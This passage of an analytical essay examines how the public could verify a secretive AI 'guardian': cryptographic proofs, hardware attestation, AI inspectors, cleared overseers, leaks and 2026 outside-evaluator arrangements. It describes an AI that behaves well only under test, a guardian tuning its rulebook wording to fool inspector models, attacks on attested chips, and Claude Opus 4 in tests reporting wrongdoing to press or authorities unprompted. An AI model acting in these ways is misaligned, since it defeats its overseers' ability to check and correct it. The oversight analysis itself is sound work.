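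The courts can also count their orders without revealing how many each judge issued. Suppose a judge has issued 7 orders. Her computer splits 7 into random numbers that add up to 7, such as 52, −90 and 45, and sends each to a different appeals court. Each appeals court adds up the numbers it receives from all the judges, and the courts then add their sums together to get the national total. The courts could work out one judge's number only if they all pooled the pieces she had sent. With twelve appeals courts and 1,000 simulated judges, the courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds. Countries that didn't want to reveal how many plots a guardian had stopped on their territory could publish a worldwide total in the same way.

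The project responded to federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith's criticism of sealed orders. In MIT CSAIL (2018), Smith called it a proof of concept and hoped court administrators would adopt the approach. The tests used made-up data, so they show that computers can do the work but not that judges and police would use the system honestly.

Goldwasser and Park go further by sealing the law as well as the records. The public could check that an agency's secret records complied with a secret law, and the agency could not back-date anything. In one version, an agency that broke a regulation would have to pay a fee but would not have to reveal what it had done. This would make secret laws harder to break, but people still could not object to the laws' contents.

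### Comparing warheads

Some secrets are contained in physical objects, such as nuclear warheads. Countries that agree to dismantle their warheads want to know that the other side is handing over real ones, but a detailed scan would reveal how the warheads work. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without learning the design of either.

The inspector sends neutrons through a warhead toward a grid of detectors. Thick or dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture. To prevent this, the country that owns the warhead secretly loads each detector with a count beforehand. For example, the owner preloads 700 on a detector that 300 neutrons should reach, and 350 on one that 650 should reach. With a genuine warhead, every detector ends up at about 1,000, and the inspector sees a blank picture.

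If a fake lets 500 neutrons through to the first detector, that detector reads 1,200. The counts vary a little by chance, but the preloaded counts vary in the same way, so the variation doesn't reveal how much of the total came from the warhead.

The owner could cheat by choosing preloads to suit the fake, so the inspector also needs a reference warhead that is almost certainly real, for example one she picks at random from missiles on duty. The owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector tosses a coin to decide which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object she is testing. If one set suits the real warhead and the other suits the fake, the owner has a 50 percent chance of getting caught, and the chance of getting away with ten fakes is 1 in 1,024.

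In 2016 researchers used this kind of method to confirm that two test objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. They did not test it on warheads.

A guardian could use a similar comparison for its equipment. Suppose it installs 10,000 sealed air sensors and people worry that some contain microphones. Experts with security clearance could open one sensor and confirm that it has no microphone. Inspectors from any country could then compare the rest with it, without learning how the sensors detect viruses. A match would show that the sensors were the same at the time, but someone could tamper with one later.

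### Chips that report what they run

Suppose the public has approved a program for the guardian and wants to know that the guardian is running that program and not another. Some modern chips can provide evidence of this through a process called remote attestation:

1. The inspector sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip computes the fingerprint of the program in its protected memory.
3. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that belongs to the hardware.
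4. The inspector checks the signature, then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.

The random number stops the operators from replaying an old answer. The chip also hides the program's data from the rest of the computer, including the owner's other software.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) presents a prototype that runs language models on protected hardware. The chip can sign the fingerprints of the model, its inputs and its answer together, which links the answer to that model. In earlier benchmarks, protected hardware slowed models by less than 7 percent. Purely cryptographic methods of running a language model on secret data can take hundreds of seconds per word or piece of a word.

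The prototype saves work by combining many fingerprints into one. It pairs them up, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats until only one is left. A guardian could use this method to cover a million log entries by publishing one fingerprint in a newspaper. Someone who wanted to confirm that her entry was among them would need only about 20 other fingerprints.

People who rely on attested hardware must trust its manufacturer, which could keep copies of the secret keys and use them to sign a false report about any program. One remedy would be to run the guardian on chips from two rival countries and require both to give the same answers, so that both manufacturers would have to cooperate to cheat.

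The chip's owner is also a threat. In 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than $1,000 to steal signing keys from protected Intel chips. It requires physical access to the computer, which a guardian's operators would have. Other attacks use clues such as timing or power consumption. Duddu and He address timing by making every answer take the same time, but their study excludes attacks on the hardware itself.

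### Inspectors that forget

Zero-knowledge proofs work well for exact questions, such as whether two account names match, but badly for questions like "Does this rulebook treat any religion unfairly?" A human inspector could answer that by reading the rulebook, but she would remember what she read.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which an AI model reads a secret and answers a question about it, after which the system erases everything except the answer. Both sides agree beforehand on the model, the question, what the model may read and which answers it may give. For example, a regulator and a company might let a model search the company's code for unsafe storage of customers' data and answer only "YES" or "NO".

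An inspector that can answer only yes or no could still reveal a lot if people could ask it enough questions. Suppose a guardian has hidden a sensor in one of a million laboratories. An attacker could find it with about 20 questions by asking each time whether it is in a particular half of the laboratories that remain. To prevent this, the two sides would have to agree on a fixed list of questions in advance and reject any whose answers would help an attacker.

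The inspector may also be wrong. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, to check three-color solutions for 1,000 small networks, which is like checking that neighboring countries on a map have different colors. It was right only 35 percent of the time. It accepted just 14 percent of the correct colorings, although 83 percent of the colorings it accepted were correct. Newer models are much more capable, and even this one wrote a working program to check the coloring more often than it judged the coloring correctly itself. For exact questions, an inspector should therefore write or use ordinary software.

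A more capable inspecting model could still be deceived. A guardian that knew which model would inspect it could test millions of wordings of its rulebook until one made the model overlook a violation. Shumailov and colleagues warn that using publicly available models makes this easier, because an attacker can practice on a copy. But both sides need to be able to examine the model they agree to use.

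The public could make deception harder by having the guardian seal its rulebook first, then choosing the inspector at random from 50 different models. A trick that fooled one model might fail on another. But a superintelligence might find wording that fooled them all, especially if companies had trained the models in similar ways.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof can show only that a system meets the requirement somebody wrote down. Kim (2017) makes this objection to the proposals of Kroll and colleagues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*. Bias often comes from society rather than the code, so applying a rule correctly can't guarantee a fair result. Suppose a guardian inspects any laboratory with three past violations, and human inspectors have always visited laboratories in poor countries more often. Those laboratories will have more recorded violations even if they are as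 safe as the others. The guardian could prove that it followed the rule every time and still unfairly single out laboratories in poor countries.

*Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a blog post about the same research, recommends starting with the facts that overseers most need to know. It suggests looking for "invariants", facts about a system that hold whatever happens to it. An invariant for a guardian might be that it never closes a laboratory without an order from an outside panel.

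Nobody knows how to prove much about the behavior of a huge neural network. But engineers could prove the invariant for a small program that controls the laboratory's locks and ignores any command without the panel's signature. Kroll and colleagues explain that no method can decide such questions for every program, but engineers can design particular programs to make proofs possible. The locks would then obey the rule even if nobody understood the guardian, though the proof wouldn't cover a robot breaking down the door.

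Proofs also can't rule out unlogged acts. Frankle and colleagues say that technology alone can't force a log to match real events. If an agency sends a company a request that it hasn't posted on the ledger, the company can report the omission. But if the two collude, they can post nothing, and the public will see nothing wrong. A judge might discover the missing entry only if prosecutors later use the data in court.

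A biologist whose order vanished could complain if the ledger had no record of it, but she would have no reason to check if she blamed the courier. The public could reduce this danger by having DNA suppliers, police forces and laboratory locks reject any command from the guardian that didn't appear on the ledger. This safeguard would fail if the guardian had secret agents or machines of its own.

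A superintelligence might also break the cryptography. No commitment can both hide its text and prevent that text from being swapped for another when the parties have unlimited computing power. A commitment that hides its text completely must be consistent with every possible text, so someone with that much power could open it to a different one. If it can open to only one text, they could work out what that text is.

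Frankle and colleagues favor perfect secrecy for national security records. This makes sense for police, who can't break the mathematics, but a guardian might be able to, since AI found weaknesses in widely used encryption in 2026. The proofs in their tests also rely on elliptic curves, so an attack like the one people suspected in December 2026 might let someone forge them.

The public should therefore generally prefer commitments that even a superintelligence could not alter, and accept that a very capable attacker might one day read them. That risk would be acceptable for an inspection rule that the guardian will publish in ten years anyway, but not for the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.

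### When checking exposes the guardian

Governments would also want to check one another, for example to make sure nobody was secretly building a hostile superintelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six ways of checking large AI projects. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Having several independent methods would help, because an engineer might report a secret data center that had no monitoring devices. But many of the technologies had not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

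Checking can endanger the party being checked. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough to prove that a country is complying, but not so much that it threatens that country's security. Often no arrangement meets both conditions, so the countries keep building weapons. Their cases include Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces.

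This problem would be worst for the guardian's own computers. To confirm that they were running the approved program, inspectors would need access to the chips, which could also let them sabotage the chips or steal the keys. If inspectors from 20 countries knew where all the computers were, those countries' spy agencies would probably know too.

Random checks could reduce the exposure. Suppose the guardian runs in 12 data centers and can keep working if it loses several. Each year the inspectors visit three at random without warning, and the guardian then moves its work from those three to new sites. If two of the 12 were always running a forbidden program, the inspectors would have about a 55 percent chance of missing both in one year, but only about a 5 percent chance of missing both five years in a row. The inspectors would know the locations of only a few centers at a time, and that information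 would soon be out of date. However, this works only if the guardian has declared all its data centers.

The trade-off is much easier to manage when the public and attackers want to know different things. The public may want to check that there are no more than 500 sensors, while an attacker wants to know where they are. A zero-knowledge proof can confirm the limit without revealing the locations. But it can't protect a secret when the statement being proved is itself dangerous to reveal. If a guardian proved that it knew how to break a widely used kind of encryption, the proof would hide the method, but attackers would still learn that one existed.

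### When the guardian outstrips its overseers

All these methods produce evidence that humans or their computers must judge. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure works when a company is hiding something its overseers could understand, but not when the system is more capable than they are. He distinguishes six kinds of opacity. The examples for a guardian are new:

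| Kind of opacity | Source of the problem | Example for a guardian | Does disclosure help, according to Rost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The owner hides something that others could understand | Its builders keep a simple screening program as a trade secret | Yes |
| Complexity | There is too much to review | It intervenes ten million times a year | Partly |
| Regulatory | Specialists turn a public principle into a technical standard | The law says "fair", and engineers decide what score counts as fair | Partly |
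| Epistemic | No suitable method of measurement exists | Nobody can prove that it lacks a dangerous ability | No |
| Adversarial | The system detects tests and changes its behavior | It obeys the rules only when inspectors are watching | No |
| Self-referential | The same party sets the rules, does the checking and judges the results | It grades its own record | No |

Nuclear inspection is a poor model for checking what an AI can do, because AI is epistemically opaque. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium without being as clever as the people who built the plant. Tests can show that an AI has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Inspectors can still count chips, so an agreement that limits computing power should be easier to verify than one that limits abilities.

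Adversarial opacity already exists to some degree. Rost cites research in which advanced models recognized safety tests with nearly 80 percent accuracy. An evaluator with full access to such a model may still be unable to predict how it will behave outside the test.

The evidence for his broader pattern is weak. Rost rated six arrangements, from American sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary promises, on six questions each, and all 36 ratings are his own judgments. He says the sample can't separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. Voluntary promises rated worst, perhaps because they were voluntary. He offers the pattern as a hypothesis for other researchers to test.

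Cryptographic proofs are a partial exception to his argument, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A child who couldn't find the two numbers that multiply to 10,403 could still check that 101 and 103 do. An ordinary computer could check a guardian's proof in milliseconds, however intelligent the guardian was. Since the proof would concern an action the guardian had taken, the guardian couldn't produce it just by behaving well during tests.

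This exception covers only statements that people understand. If the guardian wrote a definition of "dangerous research" that ran to 10,000 pages of code, the biologist would learn very little from a proof that her work met it. People outside the guardian should write the statements it has to prove, so that it doesn't choose what it is tested on, and they should use terms that a legislator could follow.

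## What secrecy costs in accountability

A proof can show that a guardian followed its rule, but people need accountability to make someone answer for a bad rule. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

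Accountability requires information, debate and judgment, and Rost uses these conditions to compare ways of governing AI. American regulation of medical devices that use AI meets all three. Manufacturers must submit evidence before they can sell a device, advisory committees meet in public, and the Food and Drug Administration can recall unsafe devices. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime, does worse. Its maker withholds information as trade secrets, and nobody has to justify the program's mistakes before a regular forum. Some jurisdictions have restricted or dropped such programs, so the condition of judgment is partly met.

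Suppose a guardian closes a laboratory by mistake. What accountability remains depends on what its operators hide:

| What the operators hide | What happens after the mistake | Condition lost |
|---|---|---|
| That the guardian exists | The owner blames somebody else, and no forum ever hears the case | All three |
| The record of its interventions | Legislators can't find out how many closures were mistakes | Information |
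| Its reasons, or how it interprets its rules | Everyone knows about the closure, but nobody can argue about whether it was justified | Debate |
| Which official approved the closure | A court finds the closure illegal but can't hold anyone responsible | Judgment |
| What an overseer found | The overseer knows about the mistake but can't tell the people who could correct it | Judgment |
| Next week's inspection schedule | Legislators can examine the schedule the week after | None |

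The last kind of secret costs so little because accountability, in Bovens's sense, looks back at what an actor has already done.

Bovens points out that ombudsmen and auditors often can't punish anyone. They expose problems, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. An overseer who must keep her findings secret can't rely on this pressure, so she needs the power to stop the guardian herself.

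### Secrets that protect nobody

A secrecy rule reduces accountability more than it needs to if officials use it to hide harmless information. People who have worked with American secrets generally think this happens often. In 1997 a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan quoted Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council, who estimated that only 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets. At a congressional hearing in 2004, the Pentagon official Carol Haave estimated that about half of classified information was overclassified. William Leonard, who ran the office that oversees the classification system, thought it might be even more. Thomas Kean, who led the official inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001, said three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified.

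None of these people measured a random sample, and they had seen different documents, so their exact figures mean little. But they were insiders, and one of them was responsible for making the system work.

In 1971 Erwin Griswold, the government's top courtroom lawyer, asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication. He thought that officials who classified documents worried mainly about embarrassment.

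Officials overclassify partly because they are punished for only one kind of mistake. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that releasing a memo would help an enemy. An official who releases it may lose her job if an enemy benefits, but if she classifies it needlessly, probably nobody will notice. She will therefore classify it even if thousands of people could have used it. In their 2011 Brennan Center for Justice report, *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, Elizabeth Goitein and David Shapiro proposed making officials explain each decision in writing, auditing the explanations and penalizing people who repeatedly classify too much.

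Moynihan added that agencies hoard secrets because secrets are valuable in dealings with other agencies. An official who knows something her rivals don't has an advantage in any argument with them.

A guardian could remove some causes of needless secrecy. It would have no job to lose, and it could reconsider every secret each night. But it could also find a reason to hide almost anything, since nearly any fact might help an attacker who combined it with enough others. An outside panel could check by reviewing a random sample of 400 of the guardian's secrets each year. If 100 were needless, the panel could estimate that 21 to 29 percent of all the guardian's secrets were too.

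Keeping too many secrets also makes the important ones less secure. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Potter Stewart warned that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", because people stop taking the system seriously.

### A law that nobody could read

Secrecy about what a law means can prevent debate even when anyone can read the law. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, let the FBI ask for business records relevant to an authorized investigation. The requests went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side.

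In 2006 the court began ordering telephone companies to hand over records of nearly all their customers' calls to the National Security Agency. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The government argued that all the records were relevant because the agency could find terrorists' contacts only by searching the whole collection. An ordinary reader of the law would probably not have guessed that "relevant" could cover the records of nearly every customer's calls.

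Some legislators knew, including Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee. He warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the act, but he couldn't say what the interpretation was. That year the Justice Department prepared a classified description for other members of Congress, but the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House, which voted to renew the act.

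*USA Today* reported in 2006 that the agency was collecting phone records. Officials would not confirm the story, and outsiders did not know about the court's orders or its reading of Section 215. In June 2013, *The Guardian* published one of the orders, which Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, had copied.

The order enabled the American Civil Liberties Union to sue, because the group was a customer of the company named in the order. Four months earlier, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to another surveillance law because the people suing couldn't show that the government was likely to be monitoring them.

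In 2014 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court agreed in 2015 that the program was unlawful. Congress then ended the bulk collection, required the government to publish the secret court's significant opinions or summaries of them, and arranged for outside lawyers to present other arguments to the court.

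The secret interpretation may not have been absurd, since one federal judge upheld the program after it became public and the secret court continued to approve it. But the interpretation lasted seven years in secret and ended after two years of open argument, which the program's defenders should have had to face in 2006.

### Errors that survive in closed groups

Bovens lists learning among the purposes of accountability, because officials who must explain their failures may find out how to avoid them. Like Sandberg, Sissela Bok argues in her 1982 book *Secrets* that secrecy shuts out the criticism that would correct mistakes. She thinks this is especially dangerous when the people keeping secrets also hold power.

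Moynihan argues in his 1998 book *Secrecy* that secrecy also misleads the people who keep it, because they start to look down on information that everyone has. He gives the example of a survey that the American researcher Lloyd Free organized in Cuba in 1960, which found strong support for Fidel Castro in the cities. The following April, the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, partly in the hope of starting an uprising. No uprising came, and Castro's forces defeated the exiles within three days. The survey was not secret, and Moynihan suspects that officials would have paid more attention to it if it had been.

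After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, President John F. Kennedy told an editor of *The New York Times* that the paper could have saved the government from a colossal mistake by printing more about the plan.

But some closed groups correct their errors well. At Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb, General Leslie Groves wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required, but Oppenheimer persuaded him to let them discuss their work with one another. In 1944, experiments showed that the laboratory's planned plutonium bomb would begin to explode too early and blow itself apart. Within weeks, Oppenheimer had reorganized the laboratory around the more difficult implosion design.

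Unlike the planners of the invasion, the scientists could test their beliefs in a laboratory. A guardian working in secret could likewise discover that a vaccine doesn't work, but it would have more trouble discovering that people would rather accept a small risk of disease than have sensors in their homes. People can't tell it what they think of a plan they have never heard of.

A superintelligence acting in secret could predict what people would say about its plan, perhaps very accurately, or ask a thousand copies of itself to criticize the plan. But the copies would tend to share its mistakes, and if the predictions were wrong, nobody outside would know enough to object.

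### What cleared overseers catch and miss

The usual remedy is to show the secrets to courts, legislative committees and inspectors. These bodies have caught serious abuses, especially when they could look for themselves.

The surveillance court allowed analysts to search the phone records for a number only if they had reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. In January 2009, government lawyers told the court that the NSA had been comparing new phone records every day with an "alert list". Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met the standard. The agency had described the list inaccurately to the court for more than two years.

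Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the court's protections had been violated so often that a critical part of them had "never functioned effectively". For several months, he made the government get the court's permission for nearly every search. The court could impose consequences once it knew about the violations, but it knew about them only because the government had reported them. Walton said in 2013 that the court had to rely on the information the government gave it and couldn't investigate violations for itself.

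The court had the same weakness when the FBI asked to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Judges approved the surveillance four times. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications. His staff had read the underlying files and interviewed more than 100 witnesses. In an ordinary trial, a defense lawyer might have found some of the errors, but Page couldn't contest applications he didn't know about.

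Legislators sometimes receive information without being able to discuss it. In 2003 the White House briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on a secret surveillance program. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate the program fully because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult his staff. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope as a record of his objection. Rockefeller had received information, which is Bovens's first condition, but he had very little opportunity to discuss it, which is the second.

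The Senate Intelligence Committee oversaw the CIA's interrogation program better once it could read the agency's files. The CIA began holding and brutally interrogating terrorism suspects in 2002, but the full committee learned about the program only in September 2006, on the day President George W. Bush announced it. After a newspaper revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, the committee investigated. Its staff searched more than six million pages of CIA records and concluded that the agency had repeatedly given inaccurate information to Congress and the White House.

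The CIA disputed some of the conclusions. During the investigation, its employees also improperly searched computers used by the committee's staff, and the agency's director apologized for the search.

A guardian's overseers should be able to search its records without having to request specific ones. They should also be free to consult experts and debate what they find. To search billions of entries, they would need their own AI, preferably from developers with no connection to the guardian. Even then, they could search only what the guardian had recorded.

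### Leaks as a last check

The political theorist Rahul Sagar, in his 2013 book *Secrets and Leaks*, argues that a democracy can't rely on cleared overseers alone:

1. Judges usually lack the expertise to second-guess officials about national security, so they defer to them.
2. Legislators who learn secrets can't share them with voters, so voters can't tell whether the legislators are doing their job.
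3. Another overseer to watch the first would create the same problem again.
4. The remaining check is somebody on the inside who breaks the rules and tells the public.

Sagar has reservations about leakers because nobody elected them, they may see only part of the picture, and officials often leak to win an argument with a rival. He would excuse an unauthorized disclosure if it reveals an abuse of power, rests on clear and convincing evidence, doesn't threaten public safety disproportionately, and exposes no more than necessary. The leaker should also normally give her name, because the public can't judge the motives of someone anonymous.

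Snowden gave his name, and the order he leaked about phone records revealed a program that an appeals court found unlawful. But he also took many documents about spying on foreign countries, and taking those is harder to defend under the requirement to expose no more than necessary.

A government has to punish some leakers to keep any secrets, but if it caught them all, it could hide any abuse. Sagar concludes that people have to live with leaks as an unreliable check. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, also from 2013, Pozen argues that the US government tolerates most leaks because leaking is useful to officials. This makes the check look even less reliable, since the easiest leaks to make may be the ones the government minds least.

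A guardian with AI staff could lose even this check. Suppose an abuse requires 1,000 people, each with a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is more than 99 percent. If 12 people and 1,000 AI workers that never report anything can carry out the same abuse, the chance falls to about 6 percent, and with no human staff it falls to zero. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so a large human staff may be much less likely to report abuse than this calculation suggests.

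Staff who were too loyal to leak would never give a terrorist the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, but they wouldn't expose abuse either.

Some human sources would remain. A laboratory owner could describe what happened to her, and a cleared overseer could break her oath, but the overseer would need evidence. The 2006 newspaper story about phone records achieved much less than the document published in 2013, but AI now makes convincing fake documents easy to produce. If the guardian had published cryptographic commitments to its records, an overseer who leaked a record along with its random number could prove it was real.

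### An AI that reports abuse

People could instead build the guardian's AI workers to report abuse. An AI worker could notice one illegal order among millions, and it would have no career to risk by reporting it. If the operators told it to search a critic's home, it could refuse and send the order to a court.

But somebody would have to decide what counts as abuse. The phone-records program shows how hard this could be. Suppose the NSA had used AI analysts in 2008, and their developers had trained them to report any violation of the law. If the analysts had accepted the surveillance court's interpretation, they would have had no reason to report the bulk collection. If they had relied on their own reading of Section 215, they might have reported it, and an appeals court would have agreed with them seven years later. But then AIs would have been overruling a court on the meaning of a law,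 and they might have been wrong about other laws.

The operators shouldn't write the definition of abuse, because they could leave out their own. A legislature could list abuses, such as spying on journalists or hiding records from inspectors, but the list would cover only those that legislators had thought of.

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, researchers gave the model invented evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to email and instructions to act boldly. The model sometimes wrote to the authorities or the press. An attacker who wanted a guardian's secrets could exploit this behavior by forging evidence of a crime and hoping that an honest AI would publish the relevant files. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorization, at least for now, because the company thinks that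 Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet and that mistakes could do great harm.

Even a very accurate AI would raise many false alarms. Suppose a guardian takes ten million actions a year, of which 100 are abuses. If its AI workers report 99 percent of the abuses and wrongly report 0.1 percent of the other actions, they will make about 10,100 reports, and only 99 will be correct. If the reports went to newspapers, about 10,000 legitimate secrets would come out.

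The reports should therefore go to a cleared panel first. The panel would then receive information that the operators had not chosen, which would correct the main weakness of cleared overseers. It could sort the reports with its own AI and publish the serious ones. The arrangement would still fail if the panel sided with the operators, or if the operators could retrain the AI workers without anyone noticing. A second panel, with members chosen by rival governments, would reduce the risk of collusion. To guard against secret retraining, any change to the workers' training should require the panels' consent.

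### Outside evaluators and redactions in 2026

AI companies have begun to use something like cleared overseers. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access comparable to its own staff's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators can read this material and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto publication, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

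The evaluators have already used their access to correct what the public knew. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close to 2 the estimate was and how uncertain.

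METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it is plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of an internal survey about how people used the model.

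Debate is harder when evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company has probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI that helps with the research. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could accelerate other developers. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so most of what is missing is a shallow secret, one that readers know exists.

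Readers still can't check METR's reasoning, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which could indicate whether progress will keep accelerating. He accepts the redactions as a condition of getting any report, but thinks Congress should demand the full version.

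A British parliamentary committee has already asked for the unredacted report. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on December 4. In White's letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), the company accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and calls this a trade-off. Replying the same day, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), recognizes the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argues that the company can still show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

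Byrne's distinction is sound unless the committee might leak the report. Letting rivals learn from a published version may be dangerous, since faster AI development could leave less time to make AI safe. But Anthropic would also want to keep valuable methods from competitors even if publishing them posed no danger. Someone outside the company needs to see the redacted text to judge which reason explains each redaction.

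An evaluator with more access may be able to publish a smaller share of what it learns. In October, METR published another review of Anthropic's August report, under older terms that let the company veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that the company made no redactions. The review used only the internal risk report, so METR had fewer secrets to reveal. In November, METR had better publication rights and much deeper access, and the company removed most of METR's best evidence.

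Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on private judgment in a field this young. The field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the tests without becoming safer. An accountant can certify a company's books in private because accountants agree on how to read them. Cotra argues that people who study AI risk can't develop such standards without seeing the evidence.

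Independent judgment of AI companies depends largely on the companies' goodwill. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Gyges also cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

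METR has acknowledged that its relationships with companies affect its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR set a high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

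Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced that it couldn't veto METR's reports. METR's criticisms show that an evaluator without legal power can still embarrass a company. But embarrassment holds a company accountable only if the public learns enough to be alarmed, and the company controls some of that information.

OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A limited scope can matter as much as a redaction, because evaluators can't report problems in parts of the company they never examine.

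Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

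The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider would need to know what the researchers disclosed and what the company's policies allowed to decide between these accounts. OpenAI may have had good reason to dismiss the researchers if they gave METR information it didn't need. But if METR needed the evidence to judge a risk, the company punished them for helping its own overseer. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. A guardian's operators could create the same hesitation by firing one engineer under a secrecy rule, so the overseers,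 rather than the operators, should decide what staff may tell them.
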